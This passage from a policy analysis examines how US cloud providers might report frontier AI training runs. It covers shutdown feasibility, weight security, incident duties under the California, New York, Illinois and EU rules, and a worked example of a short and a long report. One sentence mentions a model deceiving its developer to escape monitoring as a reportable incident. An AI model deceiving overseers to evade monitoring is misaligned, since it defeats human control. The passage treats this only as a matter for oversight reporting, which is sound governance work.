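A plan to stop a run covers the decision to stop and the technical steps for doing so. The provider can handle the technical steps because it controls the machines. Heim and colleagues call cutting off a customer's account "highly feasible" and say that providers already do it widely. They found that providers could not yet stop one particular model, while leaving the customer's other work running, without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could rehearse a shutdown on a test account and report how many minutes it took.

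The developer decides when a training run should stop. It might plan to stop if a half-trained model passes a certain test of hacking skill, and the provider would have no way to know that this had happened. Switching off the machines also doesn't delete the weights the developer has saved during training, so a developer with a copy elsewhere could load it onto another provider's cluster and continue.

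### The weights and incidents entries in the 2024 draft

The 2024 draft's cybersecurity entries covered the protection of trained weights and four years of incidents. They did not specify whose policies and incidents they meant, so a provider would have had to work out what it could answer.

A provider can describe its policies for buildings, hardware and its own staff without asking anyone. To cover the customer's security measures, it would have to send the customer a questionnaire or attach the customer's policy. A policy only describes what people are supposed to do. The provider could check that its own technicians followed its rules, but not that the customer's engineers followed theirs.

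Incidents are harder. Take four thefts of the same developer's weights:

| How the thief got the weights | Would the provider know? |
|---|---|
| A dishonest technician at the provider copied a disk | Yes, if its logs or staff caught it |
| A hacker broke into the provider's hypervisor | Yes, if it detected the intrusion |
| A hacker used a password stolen from the developer | Perhaps, if the developer asked for the logs afterwards |
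| An employee took a copy from the developer's office | Only if the developer or the press revealed it |

Even in the first two cases, the provider might know that somebody had accessed the customer's storage but not know that the files were weights. It would have to ask the customer what was in them.

The four-year period adds another difficulty. A developer that signed its first contract with a neocloud in 2026 may have suffered a theft in 2023 on another company's machines. The neocloud has no records from that time, and the developer has little reason to mention the theft while negotiating for scarce chips. If the neocloud wrote "none" and certified the report as complete, its answer would cover years before the developer was its customer.

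The draft could have avoided most of this by covering incidents in the provider's own systems, with a separate line for anything the customer had declared. An October 2024 rule from the same department came closer to that. To join the validated end-user programme, a data center had to describe its own arrangements. The Federal Register notice lists guards and monitoring, rules for employees' access, and plans for logging, vetting personnel and investigating incidents. Cloud companies were also asked how they managed their tenants' identities and access. Operators could answer all of this from their own files, and US officials could visit to check the answers.

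### What an independent audit adds

An auditor can check whether a provider follows the security and safety measures it reports. For example, the auditor might pick ten names from last month's entry log and check whether each person had permission to be there. An audit provides better evidence than the provider's own description, and it saves a government from inspecting every data center.

The best-known US scheme for cloud companies is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which covers services that federal agencies use and sets stricter requirements for more sensitive work. Heim and colleagues explain that US rules on arms-related data have no formal certification for cloud providers, so many choose an audit by a FedRAMP-certified firm. Heim and colleagues offer FedRAMP as an example of what standards for frontier training might look like.

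A provider could report a FedRAMP authorisation in one line, and an official could verify it. But an audit covers only particular services, and these may not include a newly opened cluster. The provider should therefore also give the authorisation's level and date, the auditor's name, and whether the audit covered the machines used in the run.

The larger omission is that audits of a cloud company do not normally cover its customers. A developer could train its model in a secure data center but keep a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server at its office.

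FedRAMP also protects government information in general, while model weights pose an unusual security problem. They may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, a thief can copy them in minutes, and many of the developer's engineers need to work with them every day. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels according to the attacker a developer could withstand, from amateurs at the first level to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth.

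RAND's security levels are more useful to officials than a record of whether a provider was audited, because each level specifies which attackers the precautions should stop. But many of RAND's recommendations are for the developer to carry out, such as keeping copies of the weights in few places and letting few people read them. Others, such as confidential computing, need both companies. A provider could report which level its own buildings and hardware would support, but it could not claim that level for the model, since an attacker will look for whichever company has weaker security.

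### What developers already report

Developers' own legal duties on security and safety have grown quickly. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment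 of the risks from using its models internally.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same list but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the list and adds an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a step beyond the other two states. New York also considered an audit, but the final version left it out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

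In December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's developer register and whistleblower protections start the same day, but its framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

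| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |
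| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a framework and then a report on each model, and they state which kinds of attacker their security should withstand.

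A developer that rents its machines has to ask the cloud company about physical infrastructure, including the guards, locks and firmware, which reverses the usual flow of information. The developer's report on these items relays the provider's statement, so a report from the provider would be closer to the source.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audit with the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, under which developers mostly assess and describe themselves. The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, see unredacted documents and report any material departure from SB 315's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The audit is a much stronger check on safety work than a cloud company could provide, because the auditor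 can read the test results.

The auditor judges only whether the developer has complied with the Act, which lets the developer choose its own thresholds and precautions. A developer could therefore pass by meeting modest security goals. The laws' supporters accept this freedom for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

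### Stolen weights and the state laws

The three state laws do not always require a developer to report a theft of model weights. Each covers unauthorised access to weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, that clause would not require the developer to report the theft. Other parts of the definition might apply, for instance if the model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, but an ordinary theft would not meet them.

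The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act, since repealed, was broader. It counted the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The EU's code of practice is also broader, and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the theft of its weights.

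It makes little sense to wait for an injury before reporting stolen weights. A government can do most in the first days after a theft, when it may still be able to trace the files or warn other developers about the method. The harm might come a year later, after the thief has adapted the model, and investigators might never connect it to the theft. Ziosi and colleagues list serious-incident reporting among the areas California still has to improve.

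### What a provider's copy would add

Including a copy of a large developer's safety framework in a provider's report would add almost nothing. The framework is already on the developer's website, and California requires the developer to publish the new version within 30 days of a material change. A copy in the provider's report could easily be out of date. A link would give readers the current version, and the provider would not have to certify what the framework says.

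The copy would also come too early to include the most interesting safety results. A provider reports when training is about to start, before there is a model to test, so it could relay only a plan for testing. California's summaries are due by the model's release, which may be months after the provider has filed.

A better reason to ask providers about security is that some developers fall outside these laws. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations without counting as a large developer. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a released model, but California would not require it to publish a security framework or a risk assessment. A foreign developer might rent American machines for training and never offer the model in any of the three states. In such cases the provider may be the only company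 officials can ask, though it would still be repeating what the customer told it.

No state law on frontier AI collects information about the provider's own security, because the Acts in California, New York and Illinois put their duties on developers. A short entry on the site's audits, the keys the provider holds and any break-in at the provider would give officials facts that the published frameworks may not contain.

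### When two reports disagree

Supporters of a longer form argue that duplication is useful because officials can compare the provider's and the developer's accounts of the same precautions and investigate any differences. This is a good argument for items on which each company has its own records.

Suppose a developer states in its framework that only its own employees can access its weights, but the provider's log shows that a provider technician opened the developer's storage in March to repair a fault. The developer may have worded its claim carelessly, or may not have known about the technician's access. By comparing the two reports, an official would find a security gap that neither report would have revealed alone.

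Comparing the developer's and provider's reports can also show whether they agree about who holds the encryption keys. A developer might believe that it holds the only key, while the provider's system keeps a backup. The comparison can also reveal possible discrepancies about where copies of the weights are stored. If the developer says its weights never leave Virginia, but the provider's bills show that the account automatically copies files to Ireland, somebody should find out whether the weights are among them. The reports might also disagree about how quickly the provider can stop a run, and both companies would want to discover that before an emergency.

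Past breaches may be the most valuable item to compare between the provider's report and the developer's. If the provider reports an intrusion into servers the developer was using but the developer does not, the provider may never have told the developer. The developer would then have had no reason to check whether its weights had been stolen.

Safety tests do not offer the same benefit, because both accounts come from the developer. If a provider's form said that the model passed every test while the developer's published summary described a failure, the discrepancy would be worth a telephone call, but it would arise only if the developer had told two different stories or the form was out of date. A developer that wanted to mislead would give the same false answer twice. Matching accounts of a safety test therefore leave the official with only the developer's word, whereas matching accounts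 of a locked door come from two companies that have each looked at the door.

Comparisons also produce false alarms when the forms define terms differently. Suppose hackers break into a provider's servers and copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt. The theft would belong in a provider's report worded like the 2024 draft, but the developer could honestly leave it out of its incident reports to all three states. An official who took the omission for concealment would be wrong, but would still have learned of a theft that the state laws did not require anyone to report.

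## The case for a short report and the case for a long one

The January 2024 draft drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters wanted the Commerce Department to drop the reporting duty, and others wanted it to cover fewer services and companies. A few wanted providers to report more.

### The argument for a short report

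Several of the comments, taken together, support this argument:

1. A provider can vouch for the customer's identity, the estimated operations, the dates and the location, but not for most of what the long report adds.
2. Each extra field costs money and time, and exposes more of the customer's secrets.
3. Statements that nobody has verified make the whole report less reliable.
4. Officials can do without the extra fields in a first report.
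5. Therefore providers should file the short report.

Industry groups agreed that providers could not confirm many of the draft's entries. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, objected to the cybersecurity entry because providers "do not have visibility into the customer environment". It added that contracts and some local laws limit what a provider may look at. A joint letter from eleven trade associations, published by CCIA (2024), made the same complaint about training practices and called the rule "not practically implementable". Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted providers to report only "the amount of compute and type of infrastructure". These groups represent companies that would have had to file reports, so they had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But Heim and colleagues found much the same limits when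 they studied what providers collect.

But the short list does not match what a provider can vouch for. It includes the expected end date, which the provider only relays from the customer, and leaves out the type of infrastructure, which the Chamber would have had providers report. BSA also objected to a requirement in the draft's identity rules that providers record where a customer would use the service from, pointing out that one customer may connect from dozens of places at once. That objection does not apply to the address of the chips.

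The official estimates give little indication of how much work each field would take. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected a report on a training run to take a provider 20 minutes on average, the same time it allowed for verifying and recording one customer's identity. That might be enough time to copy an account record and a billing estimate, but it would not be enough to obtain a four-year history of security incidents from a customer's lawyers. The Bureau may have had a simpler form in mind, because the introduction to its draft described a report with only the customer's details and the existence of the run.

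The Bureau's other figures cover much more than training reports:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to companies | $270,672 to $171.7 million | The whole proposal, including identity checks, for 25 to 1,837 companies |
| Paperwork for companies | 127,328 hours | Teaching foreign resellers the rules and processing reports |
| Cost to the government | $409,200 | Reviewing 500 notifications |

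The high estimate of total cost assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the United States also resells cloud services, which the Bureau thought unlikely. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, thought the Bureau had vastly underestimated the costs.

The Bureau's estimate of the cost of government review contains a mistake. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the Bureau gave a total of $409,200, which would be right for four hours each. If ten hours is correct, officials would spend 20 hours reading what a provider might have written in 20 minutes. A longer form could therefore cost the government more than the provider, unless the extra fields answered questions that officials would otherwise have to research.

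The risk of exposing secrets is a stronger objection than the paperwork. Amazon Web Services told the Commerce Department that the proposal could push customers towards foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft criticised "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The think tank ITIF warned that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

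A short report has this problem too, because it names the developer and shows the size and timing of its next run. A long report adds the purpose of an unreleased product and a description of its defences, which would also help a thief.

Whether unverified statements weaken the whole report depends on how the form presents them. An official might doubt the chip count after finding a false answer about safety tests, or trust the safety answer because the chip count was right. Clearly labeling each field as verified or unverified would make both mistakes less likely.

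Whether officials can do without the extra fields is the main point of disagreement with supporters of a long report.

### The argument for a long report

1. The number of operations does not show which runs matter.
2. Officials need to know more about a run early, while they can still act.
3. A provider that has to ask its customer about purpose and safety will notice problems it would otherwise miss.
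4. Therefore the first report should include purpose, configuration, and security and safety measures.

Critics and supporters of reporting largely agree that the number of operations used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), on the later proposal for developers, asked for reporting based on how models perform. BSA supported a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but admitted that it would miss powerful smaller models and catch large jobs that were not training. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called a compute threshold imperfect but probably the best option. They noted that a model may show no worrying abilities after one round of training but develop them in a later one.

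The long report would not necessarily do better. Its extra fields describe what the customer plans and how it protects the model, and they cannot measure abilities the model does not yet have. Officials also have a simpler way to sort large runs. CSET (2024), commenting on an earlier chip-export rule, suggested that the government could treat all large models alike and base its response on who was building them. A model from a company headquartered in China might then get more attention than one from a British company. The short report already contains the information needed to do this.

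Sorting by customer would miss a dangerous project at a company with a good reputation. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) proposed a new duty to report foreign customers whose use of the cloud was likely to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain. A count of operations would not identify such a customer. A form filled in by the customer might not either, because a customer building a weapon would not disclose it, and one who was making weapons easier to obtain by accident might not know.

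Some threats involve no training run. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that criminals had used Llama 2, a model anyone could download, for cyberattacks. They asked the Bureau to explain why it wanted to monitor training rather than the use of finished models. Without that explanation, it is hard to judge which extra fields officials need.

Officials can wait longer for extra information if the provider files well before training starts. Suppose a provider learns of a 90-day run on the day it starts and reports 15 days later. If officials take a week to read the report and the provider takes another 15 days to answer their questions, the answers arrive on day 37, when about two-fifths of the run is over. A long first report could have given officials the same information on day 15. But if the provider learns of the run when it signs a contract on 1 March, and training starts on 20 August,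 the same exchange ends on 7 April, more than four months before training. The case for asking for everything at once is therefore much stronger when customers rent at short notice.

Even then, the extra information might not be enough to act on. Allison and Triolo doubted whether the data collected under the draft would let officials judge the risks and decide what to do.

A duty to ask can make a provider look more closely at a customer when there is evidence it can check. For example, a provider that has to name a customer's parent company will probably check a register. But if it has to describe the customer's safety tests, it will probably send a questionnaire, and it will learn little from the answers unless they conflict with something it already knows.

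The i2Coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's certificate that its model did not meet the reporting conditions. It cited a US rule on television captions, under which a distributor may rely on a programme maker's certificate unless it knows or should know that the certificate is false. Under a similar rule for training, the customer's statements would determine whether the provider had to file a report, as well as what went into it. The exception for false certificates would matter a great deal, because a provider's usage records can contradict the customer.

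The Center for AI Policy complained that the draft concentrated on companies' written procedures and did little to check whether companies followed them. It wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of cases every year, showing how it had applied its procedures to real customers. This would test a provider's work better than a long form, although the Center proposed it for identity checks and measures against abuse, not for training reports.

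The argument for a long report also depends on the provider being the right company to ask, which is usually true only when the developer does not report to the same government.

### A legal objection to both reports

Cutting fields would not have solved the draft's main legal problem. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects customer records held by companies that offer data storage or processing to the public. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, explained that such a company generally cannot give those records to the government without a subpoena, court order or other legal process. Exceptions include customer consent and life-threatening emergencies. Salgado had directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt had been the chief lawyer for the US intelligence director's office. They argued that neither an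 executive order nor a regulation can override the Act.

CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, and BSA applied the Act to the draft's entries:

| Entry in the draft | What the government would need |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and means of payment | A subpoena |
| Internet addresses and times of access | A subpoena according to BSA; possibly a court order according to CDT |
| Operations, dates, training practices and cybersecurity | A court order, or a warrant if they reveal the contents of communications, according to BSA |

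Trade groups including SIIA (2024) also saw a conflict with the Act. On this reading, even a report containing only a name and an estimate of operations would be unlawful without legal process. A longer report would make the conflict somewhat worse, because details of the customer's work are more likely to reveal the contents of its communications.

CDT supported the department's goal of stopping cyberattacks but wanted it to drop the reporting duty or limit it to companies outside the Act. Congress could also create an exception. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) asked Congress to explicitly authorise the separate developer reports. A provider might instead write consent into its contracts, but a court might question consent that customers had to give to get any service.

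### What banks report

US banks file two kinds of report that resemble the short and long reports debated here. A currency transaction report records who was involved in a large cash transaction, how much money changed hands and when. The bank must file it within 15 days, even if it suspects nothing. A suspicious activity report covers a transaction that may involve a crime. The bank generally has 30 days after detecting the facts to file it, and includes a narrative explaining what happened and why it looked wrong. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

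The short compute report is like the cash report, because size triggers both and both contain mostly facts from the filer's records. The long report is a weaker match for the suspicion report, because a bank's narrative describes what the bank noticed, while many of the long report's extra fields contain what the customer said about itself. A closer match would be a provider's note that its power readings contradicted what its customer had said.

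Like banks, compute providers could report routine facts separately from suspicions. They could file the same short form for every large run and add a narrative only when something looked wrong. The narrative would need its own rules on secrecy and legal protection, since few providers would want the customer to find out about it.

Voci objected to any comparison between cloud companies and banks. Banks verify identities under international agreements and shared standards, while the cloud industry has neither, and foreign providers generally do not verify their customers. These differences are a good reason to expect weaker identity checks from a cloud company and to worry that customers will leave, but they are not an argument against the division between facts and suspicions.

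Banks also file far more reports, millions of each kind every year, so officials have to rely on computers to sort them. The Bureau expected 500 notifications. At 20 hours each, they would take 10,000 hours, or roughly the working year of five or six officials. A government with so few reports could read a page of text with each one, if the text were useful.

### Designs between the two

The Bureau could keep the draft's power to ask for more information but shorten the first report, so that most customers would disclose less. BSA called this power "vague and overbroad", but the Bureau could address that complaint by publishing a list of possible questions.

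The more serious problem is that officials have to decide whom to question using only the short report. In it, a respectable company training a model on dangerous biology would look much like the same company training a chatbot. Officials would probably question customers from rival countries and leave the rest alone. Sending the full questions to a random sample of the other customers would help, but would still miss most of them.

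A provider could pass on the customer's answers, mark them "relayed", and narrow its certificate to match. Officials would get the information early and know how far to trust it.

But providers could come to use "relayed" for every field because it is the easiest answer. A provider that could verify a customer's parent company in an hour might copy the customer's statement instead, since the label would protect the provider if the statement were false. The form would have to list the fields a provider may relay and require the provider to compare each answer with its own records before using the label.

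The developer and the provider would write separate reports, linked by a shared run number. The developer would cover the run's purpose and safety and the provider would cover the hardware, so each company would answer questions about what it knew.

BSA proposed a simpler version in which foreign customers would report how much computing power they use, and the provider would only check that they had reported. This would reduce the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because the customer would disclose its own information. But the government would lose the provider's independent count, so a customer could report half its true use and still pass the check.

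Keeping both reports preserves that count, but the design depends on foreign developers agreeing to report to the US government. A French company that didn't want to report could rent chips from a provider outside US jurisdiction, and officials would receive neither report. Feldgoise and Dohmen feared this even under the original draft. They recommended starting with identity checks and waiting to require AI reports until allies had agreed to similar rules. Waiting would keep customers and the support of allies, but the US government would have no provider reports in the meantime.

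### One report, short and then long

Suppose a provider called Tidewater Compute rents 20,000 accelerators in Virginia to Verrin Ireland Ltd, a subsidiary of a French developer called Verrin SA. The run has the same size and dates as in the earlier example. Tidewater files this short report on 25 August, 15 days after the cluster's first heavy use.

| Field | Entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Verrin Ireland Ltd, Dublin | Checked: company register |
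| Ultimate parent | Verrin SA, Paris | Checked: audited group accounts |
| Developer | Verrin SA | Relayed: customer's statement |
| Operations if 8-bit | 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Estimated: 90 days at 30 to 45 per cent utilisation |
| Operations if 16-bit, as the customer states | 4.7 to 7.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Estimated: same assumptions and the customer's stated format |
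| Delivery of machines | 1 August | Observed |
| First heavy use | 10 August | Observed |
| Start of training | 20 August | Relayed |
| Expected end of training | 18 November | Relayed |
| End of reservation | 31 July next year | Observed |
| Location of chips | Street address in Virginia | Observed |

An official can learn from this that a French company is probably training a model close to the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, on machines located where US authorities can inspect them. The estimate of operations is based on Verrin's statement that training will last 90 days, but Verrin has reserved the machines for much longer. If it kept training, it would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in early March, even with 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation. The official therefore has a reason to ask in November whether the run has ended.

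The long report contains all of this plus the following entries. Tidewater took the relayed answers from a questionnaire that Verrin signed on 5 August.

| Added field | Entry | Grade | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 20,000, each with a 16-bit peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | Observed | How to recalculate the estimate of operations |
| Network | One fast network | Observed | All the chips could work on one model |
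| Kind of work | Probably training | Estimated: power and network readings | The operations are probably not going to users of a finished model |
| Intended use | General-purpose assistant for offices | Relayed | What Verrin said it planned, but little about what the model could do |
| Biological sequences in training data | None | Relayed | A specific claim that an auditor or whistleblower could later disprove |
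| Release of weights | Undecided | Relayed | Verrin may let anyone download the model |
| Audit of the site | Passed in June; covered this cluster | Checked: auditor's report | Someone independent tested the provider's security |
| Encryption keys | Tidewater holds none for the customer's stored files | Observed | A thief would probably need to get a key from Verrin |
| Break-ins at Tidewater in four years | One; the intruder reached billing records | Observed | The provider has had a security failure, though not a known theft of weights |
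| Break-ins at Verrin in four years | None | Relayed | Only that Verrin reported none |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Planned before release | Relayed | Nothing about the model's abilities, because no results exist |
| Time needed to cut off the customer | 12 minutes in a rehearsal | Observed | How quickly Tidewater could stop the work in an emergency |

The hardware entries make the short report easier to check, and the estimate of the kind of work adds information that the short report lacks.

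After reading Tidewater's own security record, the official could ask whether the intruder who reached the billing records also learned which customers were training large models, and whether Tidewater had told Verrin. Neither company would necessarily have raised this without being asked.

Verrin's most useful answer is probably "undecided" about releasing the weights, because it gives the official a reason to contact Verrin before it releases weights it can't withdraw once they are public. "None" for biological sequences is more reassuring but less useful, because an honest developer and a dishonest one would both write it. The plan for tests lets the official ask about the results once Verrin has them.

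If Verrin had already notified the Commerce Department, Tidewater could replace Verrin's five answers with a run number. The official would then read the answers in Verrin's own report, where Verrin could correct them as its plans changed.
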